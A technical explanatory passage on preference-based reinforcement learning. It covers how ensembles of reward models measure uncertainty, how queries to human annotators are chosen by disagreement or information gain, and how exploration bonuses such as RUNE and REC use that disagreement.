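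Osband and colleagues tested this on an N-by-N grid in which the agent starts in the top left corner, drops one row per step and chooses between left and right. Each move right gives a small negative reward, and only an agent that moves right every time earns the reward of 1, so an agent moving at random finds it about once in 2^N episodes. They ran ensembles of 20 networks on grids of up to 60 by 60. With resampling alone, the agents failed on the larger grids. A penalty for moving away from the starting weights, similar to the one in *RewardUQ*, helped little or not at all. Only prior functions scaled to the larger grids. In linear models, however, the penalty works as well as a prior function, so it may still be adequate for small networks on top of a shared language model.

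Dwaracherla and colleagues compared the three sources on synthetic data and on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. Prior functions made little difference to predictions about single inputs but clearly improved predictions about several at once. These can differ if, for example, a route is equally likely to be one that everybody likes or one that everybody dislikes. Any single answer is then a 50–50 guess, but ten answers will all be the same. An ensemble predicts this only if its members disagree about the route. Resampling added nothing to well-tuned prior functions when the noise was even, and discarding half the photographs for each member made predictions worse. Resampling did help when the experimenters corrupted a quarter of the labels in some classes and none in others. Human comparisons probably resemble this uneven case, since people repeat their choices less often when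 the options are close. This is a good argument for using both prior functions and resampling.

These experiments show what makes members differ, but not whether they differ most where visits are fewest. Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan (2023), in *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, mapped this on a grid with the same layout as Osband's. At several points in training, they plotted 1/(visits + 0.1) for every state next to the ensemble's disagreement, and the two behaved similarly as the agent explored more of the grid. But their ensemble predicted future rewards that the environment supplied on every visit, and they had built diversity into it by using prior functions and members that represent their predictions in different ways. There appears to be no published map that compares visit counts with the disagreement of reward models fitted to human judgements.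 For those models, the claim that disagreement is larger at the edge of the explored states rests on derivations from simpler models and on such indirect evidence.

### What happens if the starting rewards are made equal

Random starting functions help in measuring disagreement but make training the agent harder. Verma and Kambhampati (2023) studied this problem in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, using gridworlds of 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 cells, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. A simulated annotator preferred whichever segment stayed closer to the goal.

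Standard schemes draw the starting weights evenly, but the resulting rewards are uneven. Verma and Kambhampati call them "patchy" because a few cells have peaks and the values fall off smoothly around them. The pattern changed considerably with the random seed, and the agent did much better when the untrained rewards happened to point towards the goal. An agent that follows an untrained reward collects its first clips around accidental peaks, so people may have to compare nearly identical clips.

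Before any comparisons begin, they let the agent explore for 15 episodes without reward, then train the reward model once to output 0.4 in every state the agent had visited. In the smaller grid, almost every cell then had a reward of 0.4. In the larger grid, the rewards were not fully uniform, but they were more even than before in unseen cells far from the start. Over three runs per method, the agents earned more on average and varied less between runs than with standard starting weights. Setting all the weights to zero also gives equal rewards, but those agents did badly. This is expected because in a ReLU network with all weights and biases at zero, training can change only the final layer's bias, which cancels in every comparison of equally long segments.

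The formula for wide networks implies that Verma and Kambhampati's method could eliminate disagreement, though they did not measure it. If f₀ is 0.4 everywhere in every member, all members have the same output after training, and disagreement vanishes across the grid. The standard deviation in the far corner, which may have been the largest, falls to near zero even though nobody has answered any questions about that corner. In networks of ordinary width, some disagreement would remain because Θ still varies between members.

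The closest test comes from Kobayashi and colleagues, who subtracted each network's starting function from its output, so that every member effectively began at zero. They checked how well disagreement identified unfamiliar images. For networks trained on handwritten digits, a random picture of clothing produced more disagreement than a random digit 97% of the time in an ordinary ensemble and 92% after the subtraction. For handwritten letters, the figure fell from 93% to 87%. But in a much larger network trained on CIFAR10, the subtraction improved detection on most of the test sets. Giving networks the same starting values can therefore remove useful disagreement, but it doesn't always.

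An ensemble may be able to provide both even rewards and useful disagreement. If the agent trains on the mean of K members with independent starting functions, the unevenness of the mean shrinks by a factor of √K, while the standard deviation between members stays the same. Sixteen members would cut the unevenness to a quarter. This approach takes more computation than a single pass of pre-training, and the gain would be small with the three members that Liang and colleagues used.

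### Agreement where nobody has labelled

Even members with different starting functions can give the same answer far from the data, most simply when their outputs reach a limit. Liang and colleagues kept rewards between −1 and 1, and *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2022) used tanh to keep rewards in an 8-by-8 gridworld between −1 and 0. Suppose three members have learned slopes of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 per cell. Ten cells out, their raw outputs are 4, 6 and 8, with a standard deviation of 2. After tanh, all three are above 0.999 and the standard deviation is 0.0004. If one slope had been negative, that member would be at the opposite limit and the disagreement would be close to its maximum. Calculating the standard deviation before applying the limit avoids the problem.

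Members can also drift towards a common default. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The outputs tended to approach a constant, usually close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. The trend held across repeated training runs. Unfamiliar inputs overlap less with the directions the weight matrices have learned to pass on, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output.

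In one experiment, networks predicted the reward for naming the object in a photograph, which was +1 for the right class out of ten, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A blind guess earns −3.5 on average. As the experimenters added noise to the photographs, the predictions moved towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. An ensemble of such networks would agree closely on these values for a picture that none of them could recognise. The agent would then abstain, which is sensible here, but only because the values the predictions default to happen to favour caution.

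With rated states, the default would be the average rating. Members trained on resampled data have slightly different averages, but with 100 ratings these differ by only about a tenth of the spread of the ratings. Disagreement could therefore be lower far from the data than in a cell with four or five ratings, the reverse of the usual pattern. With comparisons, the default is harder to predict because adding any constant to all the rewards fits the comparisons equally well. The network's output bias gets no training signal and stays near its starting value, which is usually close to zero in every member, so a shared default is at least plausible.

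Kang and colleagues limit their claim to high-dimensional inputs, and they found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network. A reward model that receives only a cell's two coordinates is closer to the networks that extrapolate in straight lines. In the same gridworld, disagreement could therefore rise at the frontier when the models receive coordinates and fall when they receive camera images.

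Larger members may also agree more. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) averaged several networks to make each member. As the number of networks per member rose, disagreement fell even far from the training data and became worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Averaging explains the fall, since the mean of 25 independent networks varies a fifth as much as one network. The paper suggests that a single large network may behave like such an average. Architecture can have a similar effect. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks designed for graph-structured data learned different weights but nearly the same function, and kept agreeing when the inputs shifted and their errors grew.

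### The coin at the end of the level

In all these cases the members have learned little about the distant states. Members can also agree because they have all learned the same wrong rule. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end. When the experimenters moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, consistently across random seeds.

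These agents trained on the game's true reward, but the same ambiguity arises when the reward is learned. Suppose people compare clips from the training levels and always prefer the ones in which the agent gets the coin. The agent also reaches the right-hand end in all of those clips. A reward for the coin and a reward for the right-hand end give every clip the same total, so they have the same Bradley-Terry loss however many comparisons people make. Resampling doesn't distinguish them either, because every sample comes from the same levels.

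If five reward models have all learned "go right", they all score a coin in the middle of a level as 0, and the standard deviation is 0. If three of them have instead learned "reach the coin", the scores are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the standard deviation is 0.55. The labels are identical in both cases, so the disagreement depends on whether training happened to find both rules. The consistency across seeds suggests that it often won't. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. If networks generally favour colour over shape in this way, starting five of them from different weights will not produce a balanced set of hypotheses.

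Researchers can search for the missing rule deliberately. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent explore 50 levels of the game *CoinRun* with the coin in new places and no reward. They then used these unlabelled levels to find two rewards that both fitted the training data, "go right" and "reach the coin". A person chose between them by looking at two pictures, which took one bit of feedback. After further training, the agent got the coin in 72% of new levels, compared with 59% for a standard agent and 56% for one that kept moving right. The algorithm is proprietary and the test covered one game with two obvious candidate rules, so it is unclear how well the method would work with many candidates.

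More varied training levels also separate "go right" from "go to the coin". Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. But it is hard to know which variation to add, and an ensemble whose members have all learned "go right" does not reveal that the coin's position matters.

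Disagreement is therefore stronger evidence that the labels leave a reward uncertain than agreement is that they determine it. Each member is one reward function that fits the labels. If two members fit equally well and differ about a state, the labels don't determine that state's reward. Even if twenty members agree, there may be other functions that fit just as well and differ, but that training never found. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks used in place of engineering simulations, similarly notes that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even if their shared prediction is wrong.

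Drawing a conclusion from high disagreement also requires that the members share a zero point and that each fits the labels. The second requirement is one reason *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) tests members separately on new comparisons and resets weak ones. The size of the disagreement depends partly on the designer's choices. Zanger and colleagues scaled their prior functions by 20 in one set of tasks and by 3 in another, after searching for the values that worked best. A larger scale increases disagreement in states far from all labels, even though the labels and what they reveal about people's preferences stay the same.

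## The case for asking people where the models disagree

If disagreement among reward models shows that the labels leave a reward unsettled, the natural response is to collect more labels where the models disagree. A comparison gives at most one bit of information, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, so a reward model may need thousands of them. Clarke adds that automating a task is pointless if answering the system's questions is more work than doing the task. A question usually adds little information when all the models already predict the same answer, so proponents of this approach say the system should ask where the predictions differ most.

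The choice of question can matter a lot, as in the five-cell corridor with 40, 20, 10 and 5 answers on its links. The estimated gap between the two end cells has a variance of 1.5. One more answer on the best-labelled link would lower this by 0.002, and one more on the worst-labelled link would lower it by 0.13. One direct comparison of the two end cells, on which ensemble members would disagree most, would lower it by 0.41 because it adds a second route between the cells.

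### Two query rules

A query rule gives every candidate pair of segments a score, and the system shows a person the pair with the highest score. Let p₁, …, p_K be the members' predicted probabilities that the person will prefer the first segment. The simplest rule uses the standard deviation of these predictions as the score. Another common rule uses the expected information gain,

H(p̄) − (H(p₁) + … + H(p_K)) / K,

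where p̄ is the average prediction and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of an answer, which is 1 bit for a toss-up and 0 for a certainty. Subtracting the members' average entropy removes the noise in the answers and leaves the part due to lack of knowledge. Machine-learning papers call this rule BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

Here are the scores for four pairs and an ensemble of four.

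| Pair | Members' predictions | Standard deviation | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss-up | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Firm split | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Mild split | 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| One dissenter | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Both rules rank the firm split highest and the toss-up lowest, but the standard deviation ranks the mild split second, while information gain ranks the dissenter's pair second. Suppose we start with equal confidence in all four members. If the person chooses the first segment in the dissenter's pair, which the ensemble gives an 11% chance, our confidence in the dissenter should rise from 25% to 93%. Either answer to the mild split raises our combined confidence in the two members who predicted it only from 50% to 70%.

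Both rules score predicted choices, not rewards, so the members' zero points don't matter if the two segments are equally long.

Entropy alone is a poor guide to which question to ask, because it can be as high when the models agree that two options are equally good as when they firmly disagree about which is better. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows this problem in a system that learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons and chooses the cell where each demonstration starts. One of the paper's gridworlds has a "jail" in the corner that the agent can't leave. All actions there are equally good, so the demonstrator chooses among them at random. An earlier rule based on the entropy of the demonstrator's actions chose the jail every time, and the system learned nothing useful. With rules based on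 information gain, it learned an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs.

### Mixed results in the first experiments

Christiano and colleagues brought the standard-deviation rule to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. By Clarke's account, they used an ensemble of three reward models, drew ten times as many random pairs of clips as they needed, and kept the pairs with the largest standard deviation. This worked better than asking about random pairs on some tasks, but made no significant difference or made things worse on others. They suspected their selection method was too crude, and a follow-up project in 2018 went back to random pairs.

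Clarke looked for the cause using simulated annotators and an ensemble of five reward models. The first experiments used CartPole, a standard test in which the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it left or right. One possible cause was that Christiano and colleagues had kept training the same reward model as answers came in, which gives early answers more influence than late ones. Retraining from scratch after each batch of answers reduced the number of labels needed, but it did so for both random querying and querying by information gain.

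Batch size was another possible cause. Christiano and colleagues chose up to 500 pairs at once. If the models disagree about the lava, the highest-scoring pairs may all involve the lava, and the models would then learn little from the rest of the batch after a few answers. In CartPole, the agent needed fewer labels when Clarke chose pairs one at a time by information gain than with batches of ten.

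With both problems fixed, Clarke compared random querying with four rules: standard deviation, information gain, entropy, and a rule that favours pairs whose more likely answer has the lowest probability. None was significantly better than random over 20 runs. Estimating uncertainty with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network, avoiding the need to train several, didn't help either.

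The uncertainty estimates might have been worthless. To check, Clarke took a pool of 50 candidate pairs and added 50 copies of one of them. With random selection, about half the questions were then about the same pair, and many more labels were needed than before. Selection by information gain did about as well as it had without the copies. This suggests that the estimates contained some information and that a serious bug was unlikely. But the test is easy, because the ensemble members only have to agree about a pair whose answer they have just learned.

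A further check was less reassuring. The average information gain over the pool was higher with copies than without, at 0.16 against 0.06. It should have been lower, because half the pool offers no new information once the system has asked about the copied pair. Clarke concluded that the estimates are unreliable when labels are few, and cited an image-classification study in which information gain did no better than random choice for roughly the first 50 labels. The agent could solve CartPole with about 30 labels, so it had little left to learn by the time the members' disagreement was worth using.

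### Goals and lava

If this explanation is right, choosing queries should help on tasks that need more labels. Clarke tested this in the four-by-four gridworld. When the grid contained only a goal, 17% of clips from a randomly moving agent had a total reward of +1, so random pairs often showed what the annotator wanted. Choosing queries by information gain did no better than choosing them at random, though this was a single run. The information gain scores were low for the first ten queries, when the models had the fewest labels to learn from, and rose only afterwards.

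Clarke then put a lava cell near the goal and cut the clips to a single step. About 95% of random clips had zero reward, 4% were negative and 1% were positive. Two random clips would both have zero reward about 90% of the time, and 2% of pairs would include a clip that reaches the goal. Random querying would take about 50 questions, on average, to show the annotator the goal once. If a rule scored 50 candidate pairs before choosing one, typically one of them would include the goal. A few answers are enough to train the members to score ordinary moves alike, and the rare clips should then be the ones they still disagree about.

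Here, choosing queries by either standard deviation or information gain took fewer labels than random querying to reach the goal in 95 of 100 episodes. Choosing ten pairs at a time again made information gain less efficient. With only three random seeds per method, the finer differences could be due to chance, including the odd result that random querying did worse with an ensemble than with a single reward model. The clips were also shorter, which helped make informative ones rarer, so the lava alone may not explain the result. Still, this is direct evidence from a gridworld that asking where the models disagree can save labels when informative clips are rare.

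### Choosing questions from recorded behaviour

In Clarke's experiments, the agent's behaviour and the reward model changed together, which makes it hard to isolate the value of a question. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) avoided this problem in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* by drawing all the queries from a fixed set of recordings. They then trained the agent on the same recordings, without new exploration.

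They first checked whether the reward mattered. On many standard tasks, an agent trained on a constant reward did about as well as one trained on the true reward, so success on them is weak evidence about the reward model. The reward mattered more in mazes. In the medium-sized one, where the agent pushes a ball to a target, a constant reward cut the score from 134.6 to 30.5.

The recordings showed the ball travelling between random points. The system began with five random comparisons and added one question at a time, up to 15 in total. Each of its seven reward models voted for the segment it rated higher, and the system asked about the pair with the most evenly divided vote. This measure is coarser than the standard deviation of the predictions because it ignores how much higher each model rated the segment.

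The results below are from three runs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100. The interquartile mean gives the best and worst runs each a quarter of the middle run's weight.

| Maze | Queries | Mean | Interquartile mean | Middle run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | Random | 78.2 | 89.5 | 100.8 |
| U-shaped | Disagreement | 93.5 | 96.2 | 98.9 |
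| Medium | Random | 71.6 | 90.6 | 109.6 |
| Medium | Disagreement | 86.4 | 91.4 | 96.4 |

Shin and colleagues report the mean and interquartile mean of three runs, so the middle run's score can be calculated as twice the interquartile mean minus the mean. In both mazes, choosing questions by disagreement gives a mean about 15 points higher than choosing them at random, but a slightly lower middle score. The higher mean comes from a better worst run. In the medium maze, the worst run with random questions must have scored below zero, while the other two scored at least as well as an agent with the true reward. Fifteen random questions seem to be enough in many cases, and choosing them by disagreement may mainly protect against an unlucky draw, but three runs are too few to be sure.

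Shin and colleagues write that disagreement beat random querying on all five of their main tasks, but their results for merging traffic on a highway show random querying ahead, 110.1 to 89.0. In a small study, they also had six people instead of a simulated annotator teach the agent the goal in the medium maze. Disagreement worked best of the methods they tried, scoring 122.6 compared with 134.6 for the true reward.

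Zhou and Biyik ran a larger comparison, using 12 sets of recordings from mazes, simulated walking robots and a robotic hand. They allowed 60 questions per run and repeated every experiment with 12 random seeds. As the answers came in, they measured how well each reward model predicted preferences it had not trained on. For an ensemble of five, choosing questions by information gain gave a large and statistically significant improvement over choosing them at random.

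Choosing questions by information gain made little difference to the paper's own method, PreferenceEKF. This method trains a single network, then keeps a Gaussian distribution over 200 combinations of the network's weights. After each answer, it updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking an unknown quantity through noisy measurements. To score the next question, it draws 100 reward models from the distribution. Information gain improved the ensemble's score by 0.12 but PreferenceEKF's by only 0.01, which was not significant (p = 0.077). PreferenceEKF with random questions scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with chosen ones, so in this case a better way of learning from each answer improved the score more than better questions did.

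The rule for choosing questions also mattered. Zhou and Biyik tried disagreement, entropy and information gain with five ways of representing uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule with which all five did at least about as well as they did with random questions.

### Uncertainty that does not affect the policy

When Zhou and Biyik trained agents on the learned rewards, the five methods led to similar policies, although some of the reward models had predicted preferences much better than others. This points to the main objection to asking people wherever the models disagree, which is that a reward model can be very uncertain about states no good policy would visit, and answers about those states do not help the agent.

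*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the objection with a robot that collects food in a gridworld. The robot can make only four moves and doesn't know which foods its owner likes. Two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so two questions, about the apple and the corn, are enough to choose between them. A rule for learning the whole reward would have the robot ask about all four foods.

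The objection applies especially to the frontier, because the agent often stays away from it after finding something better elsewhere. A rule based only on disagreement can't distinguish a neglected corner that might hold the best reward in the grid from one too far away to matter.

Lindner and colleagues respond by keeping the idea of asking about uncertainty but changing what the uncertainty is about. Their method, information-directed reward learning, begins by drawing several reward functions that are plausible given the answers so far and training a policy on each. This gives a set of policies that might be optimal. The total reward a policy π expects to collect is

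G(π) = Σₛ f^π(s) r(s),

where f^π(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits counting for less. The difference between two policies' totals is then

G(π₁) − G(π₂) = Σₛ (f^π₁(s) − f^π₂(s)) r(s).

The method finds the two policies for which this difference is most uncertain, then chooses the question to ask that is expected to reduce that uncertainty most. States that both policies visit equally often don't affect the difference, however much the reward models disagree about them.

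Suppose the robot's estimates for the cherry and the pear each have a variance of 4, those for the apple and the corn each have a variance of 1, and the estimates are independent. Under a rule based on disagreement, the robot would ask about the cherry or the pear. But the difference in reward between the two routes is the apple's reward minus the corn's, which has a variance of 2. A noiseless answer about the cherry leaves this variance at 2, while one about the apple cuts it to 1. If the foods shared features, such as sweetness, a question about the cherry could be useful because it would reveal something about the apple.

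This method can still lead to questions about the frontier. If nobody has labelled a region there, some of the plausible reward functions will give it a high reward, and the policies trained on those functions will go there if the agent can reach it in time. The region is then worth asking people about until their answers rule out those policies.

Lindner and colleagues found that their rule produced better policies than its competitors with the same number of queries in ten-by-ten gridworlds with random walls. The gap was widest in a corridor where a simulated robot had to move forward and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated clips of the robot's behaviour. The table shows the regret after 20 queries, which is how far the resulting policy fell short of one trained on the true reward.

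| Query rule | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information gain about the difference between policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, with the candidate policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries by information gain about the whole reward worked no better here than choosing them at random. The robot performed much better with the rule based on policies, even though the reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. Under that rule, the first questions were about clips near the start of the corridor, and later ones moved on as the policy improved. The other rules spread their questions over the whole corridor.

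The main drawback is computing time, because the system has to keep training candidate policies. A run in the corridor took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler rules. The method's advantage was also less consistent on standard walking tasks with neural reward models and 1,400 comparisons, where it learned faster on average but did worse than random querying on a few tasks, including a running robot called HalfCheetah.

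Bajgar and colleagues show when the objection matters. In a ten-by-ten gridworld with a random reward in every cell and only two possible starting cells, they compared a rule that aims to learn the reward with one that aims to find a good policy and gives more weight to the states that policy would visit. By the 50th query, the agent was acting optimally with the policy-based rule but had a worse policy with the reward-based rule. The policy-based rule lost its advantage without the weighting by visits. In an eight-by-eight gridworld where the agent could start anywhere, the reward-based and policy-based rules did about equally well at both learning the reward and finding a good policy. When the agent can start anywhere, most states matter to some good policy, so learning the whole reward wastes few queries.

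The same reasoning partly justifies asking about the whole reward. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be the best for learning a reward that carries over to new environments. If someone moves the robot's starting point next to the pear, the two answers about apples and corn will not show whether it should pick the pear up.

### Asking only about recent behaviour

A simpler way to avoid irrelevant questions is to ask only about what the agent is doing now, as Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They observe that elaborate query rules often barely beat random ones, and attribute this to the store of past behaviour from which systems draw their queries, which includes the agent's early exploration of regions its policy no longer visits.

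Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an agent that has to reach a goal in a ten-by-ten square as quickly as possible. Both random and disagreement-based querying mostly selected segments outside the region the current policy visited. When they drew queries only from recently collected segments, the agent learned considerably faster. The learned reward could differ from the true one, but it directed the agent towards the goal and penalised detours more strictly. The change needs very little code, because a system that already stores past behaviour only has to keep a shorter history for queries.

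Hu and colleagues also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole history on several locomotion tasks, in case older behaviour revealed better options, but the agents performed worse. Locomotion may favour querying recent behaviour, however, because a slightly better way of walking is usually close to the current one. In a gridworld, if the reward model wrongly gives a short cut a low reward, the agent avoids it, so it doesn't appear in recent clips. Information-directed reward learning is less vulnerable to this mistake, because one plausible reward function that favours the short cut is enough to produce a candidate policy that takes it.

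### When asking is worthwhile

The benefit of choosing questions by disagreement depends heavily on how many labels the task needs. On HalfCheetah, Shin and colleagues started with 25, 50 or 100 random comparisons before choosing further ones. Choosing by disagreement beat random querying each time, most clearly at 50, where it scored 41.6 against 34.2. They suggest that 25 comparisons are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement is informative, while 100 random ones are enough to learn a good reward. Clarke's results fit this explanation, since random querying was hard to beat in CartPole and in the gridworld with only a goal, where a few dozen labels were enough.

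The answers also need to come from people who want roughly the same thing. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd of annotators, none of the five methods predicted the preferences well. They attribute this to differences between the annotators, which choosing better questions can't fix.

Finally, a query rule can only select useful clips if they exist. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that acts at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so there may be no clip of good driving to select. Clarke notes that human annotators partly solve this problem because they prefer clips that show even slight progress towards overtaking, whereas a simulated annotator that only counts overtaken cars rates these clips the same as any others without an overtake. But in the gridworld with lava, a clip that stops one cell short of the goal may look no better than any other. If the agent never reaches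 the goal, even a perfect query rule can't select a clip of it doing so, and the system must either invent such behaviour to show people or give the agent an incentive to go there.

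## The case for sending the agent where the models disagree

The usual incentive is an exploration bonus, extra reward for visiting states where the reward models disagree. This helps a query rule most early in training, when an agent acting at random produces uninstructive clips, as Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RIME*. A common remedy is to let the agent explore before people answer any questions and reward it for reaching states far from those it has already visited. This widens the choice of clips, but people's answers can't guide the exploration because there aren't any yet.

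Liang and colleagues make use of them through the ensemble. Their method is called RUNE, from "reward uncertainty for exploration", and it trains the agent on the reward

m(s) + βₜ u(s), with βₜ = β₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ,

where m(s) is the ensemble's mean reward, u(s) is the standard deviation between members and t counts training steps. The weight β shrinks by a fraction ρ at each step, so the agent increasingly follows the mean alone. After each round of answers, the system recalculates both terms for all the behaviour it has stored.

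### How the bonus fades

Suppose an agent can walk to any of five cells in a corridor, and only the cell where it ends the episode counts. People rate some of its visits. Before any ratings, the ensemble members' rewards for a cell have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After n ratings of that cell, the standard deviation is 1/√(n + 1), by Bayes' rule with a noise variance of 1 per rating. The weight β is 0.5.

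| Cell | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Without the bonus, the agent goes to cell 1 every time, and nobody learns what cell 5 is worth. With the bonus, it goes to cell 5. If people rate three visits there and the ratings average 0.8, the mean rises to 0.60 and the standard deviation falls to 0.50. The bonus is then 0.25 and the total is 0.85, so the agent keeps going. After 24 ratings with the same average, the mean is 0.77 and the bonus has dropped from its initial 0.50 to 0.10, so the agent now goes there because people like it. If the first three ratings had averaged 0 instead, the total would have been 0.25, and the agent would have gone back to cell 1.

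The bonus fades only because people rate the visits. If nobody does, the agent can enter cell 5 a thousand times and the standard deviation will still be 1. It will keep returning until β falls below 0.375, and by then it will have learned nothing about the cell's reward. Ensembles that predict what happens next in the environment don't have this problem. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), for example, every visit supplies new training data, so the disagreement falls without human ratings. For reward models, the simplest fix is to stop adding the bonus when people stop answering. *UBP2* does this, while RUNE's β shrinks on a fixed schedule whether or not people are answering.

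The members' zero points also matter, because the bonus depends on the rewards themselves and not on predicted choices. Suppose member 2 is 0.5 above member 1 in every well-labelled cell, 0.9 above it in one frontier cell and 0.1 above it in another. The gap in both frontier cells differs by 0.4 from the gap in the labelled cells, so they are equally uncertain. But the raw standard deviations are 0.35 in the labelled cells, 0.64 in the first frontier cell and 0.07 in the second, so the agent would get a smaller bonus for visiting the second frontier cell than for staying in the labelled cells.

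### Results with a simulated robot arm

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on a simulated robot arm with tasks such as opening a drawer. The feedback came from a scripted teacher, a program that compares clips by their true reward and makes no errors. The ensemble had three members, each with rewards limited to between −1 and 1. With β₀ set to 0.05, the bonus was less than 0.06 per step even at maximum disagreement. Since the mean reward could vary by up to 2, the bonus would have mattered mainly where the means were close.

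They added the bonus to PEBBLE, an existing method in which the agent first explores without human feedback. The versions with and without the bonus both chose questions by disagreement, so the comparison shows what the bonus adds beyond choosing questions that way. The table gives final success rates in per cent, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Task | Full number of answers | Full, no bonus | Full, bonus | Half, no bonus | Half, bonus |
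|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 10,000 | 98 ± 8 | 100 ± 0 | 94 ± 8 | 99 ± 2 |
| Sweep into hole | 10,000 | 80 ± 40 | 100 ± 0 | 80 ± 8 | 90 ± 14 |
| Unlock door | 5,000 | 66 ± 42 | 80 ± 40 | 64 ± 45 | 80 ± 40 |
| Open door | 4,000 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 90 ± 20 | 100 ± 0 |
| Close door | 1,000 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 80 ± 40 | 100 ± 0 |
| Close window | 1,000 | 94 ± 8 | 100 ± 0 | 86 ± 28 | 99 ± 2 |

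The results vary widely between runs. With five runs, 80 ± 40 means that four runs always succeeded and one never did, so the gap for closing the door comes from a single failed run. That gap could be chance, because a method that fails in 20% of runs would still succeed in five straight runs about a third of the time. The consistency across tasks is more persuasive, since the bonus raised the average in ten of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other two. The bonus also helped a different training algorithm learn to press a button, raising success from 46% to 64% with 20,000 answers and from 35% to 51% with 10,000.

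### Unfamiliar states and unclear rewards

Many exploration methods reward novelty, meaning states that the agent has rarely visited or whose consequences it predicts badly. In the earlier grid of well-rated grey cells and one unrated red cell, a novelty bonus sends the agent to the far corner because it has never been there. A bonus for disagreement about reward gives almost nothing for that trip and sends the agent to the red cell next to the start, which saves time if the aim is to find out what people want.

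Liang and colleagues compared RUNE with three novelty bonuses, which rewarded distance from earlier states, errors in predicting the next state, and disagreement among five models that predict the next state. All three made PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE learned fastest on every task they tried. It also needed no extra networks, because it used the existing ensemble of reward models. On the door-opening task, RUNE's learned reward was closer to the true one than PEBBLE's, which suggests that the bonus led to more informative clips.

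A novelty bonus has an advantage over RUNE when the reward models agree because they all learned the same wrong rule. In CoinRun, for example, if every model had learned "go right", RUNE would give no bonus for reaching a coin in the middle of the level. A novelty bonus would still reward going to the coin if the agent had rarely been there. Someone might then see a clip in which the agent reaches the coin without reaching the right-hand end.

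### Resetting weak members

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* uses a similar bonus to train a simulated drone to fly repeated vertical loops. At each step, its method, REC, draws a number from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the members' disagreement, then adds the number's absolute value to the reward. The bonus averages about 0.8 times the disagreement.

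Before each retraining, REC tests every member on the newest answers and restarts the worst one from random weights. It does this partly because a single bad member can create a bonus by itself. If four members give a state 0.5 and the fifth gives −0.5, the standard deviation is 0.45, and the agent is drawn to the state because of one model's mistake. The restart also makes the members differ again, since members trained on the same answers tend to become alike. To keep them different, REC also adds a penalty that pulls the average disagreement on labelled clips towards 0.05. The bonus on familiar behaviour therefore tends to settle at around 0.04 per step instead of fading to zero, however many answers people give.

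The experimenters added the parts one at a time, with 1,000 scripted answers and three runs per version. They report the best score during training.

| Version | Walking robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference learning | 719 ± 9 | 239 ± 158 |
| With a loss that allows for uncertainty | 778 ± 66 | 281 ± 187 |
| With the bonus as well | 829 ± 56 | 154 ± 174 |
| With resetting as well (REC) | 815 ± 43 | 382 ± 81 |
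| Hand-written reward, no preferences | 931 ± 12 | 432 ± 191 |

On the drone, the bonus worsened the results until the experimenters added resetting. They did not test resetting without the bonus, so resetting alone may explain the final improvement. Much of the difference could also be chance, because the results varied widely across the three runs.

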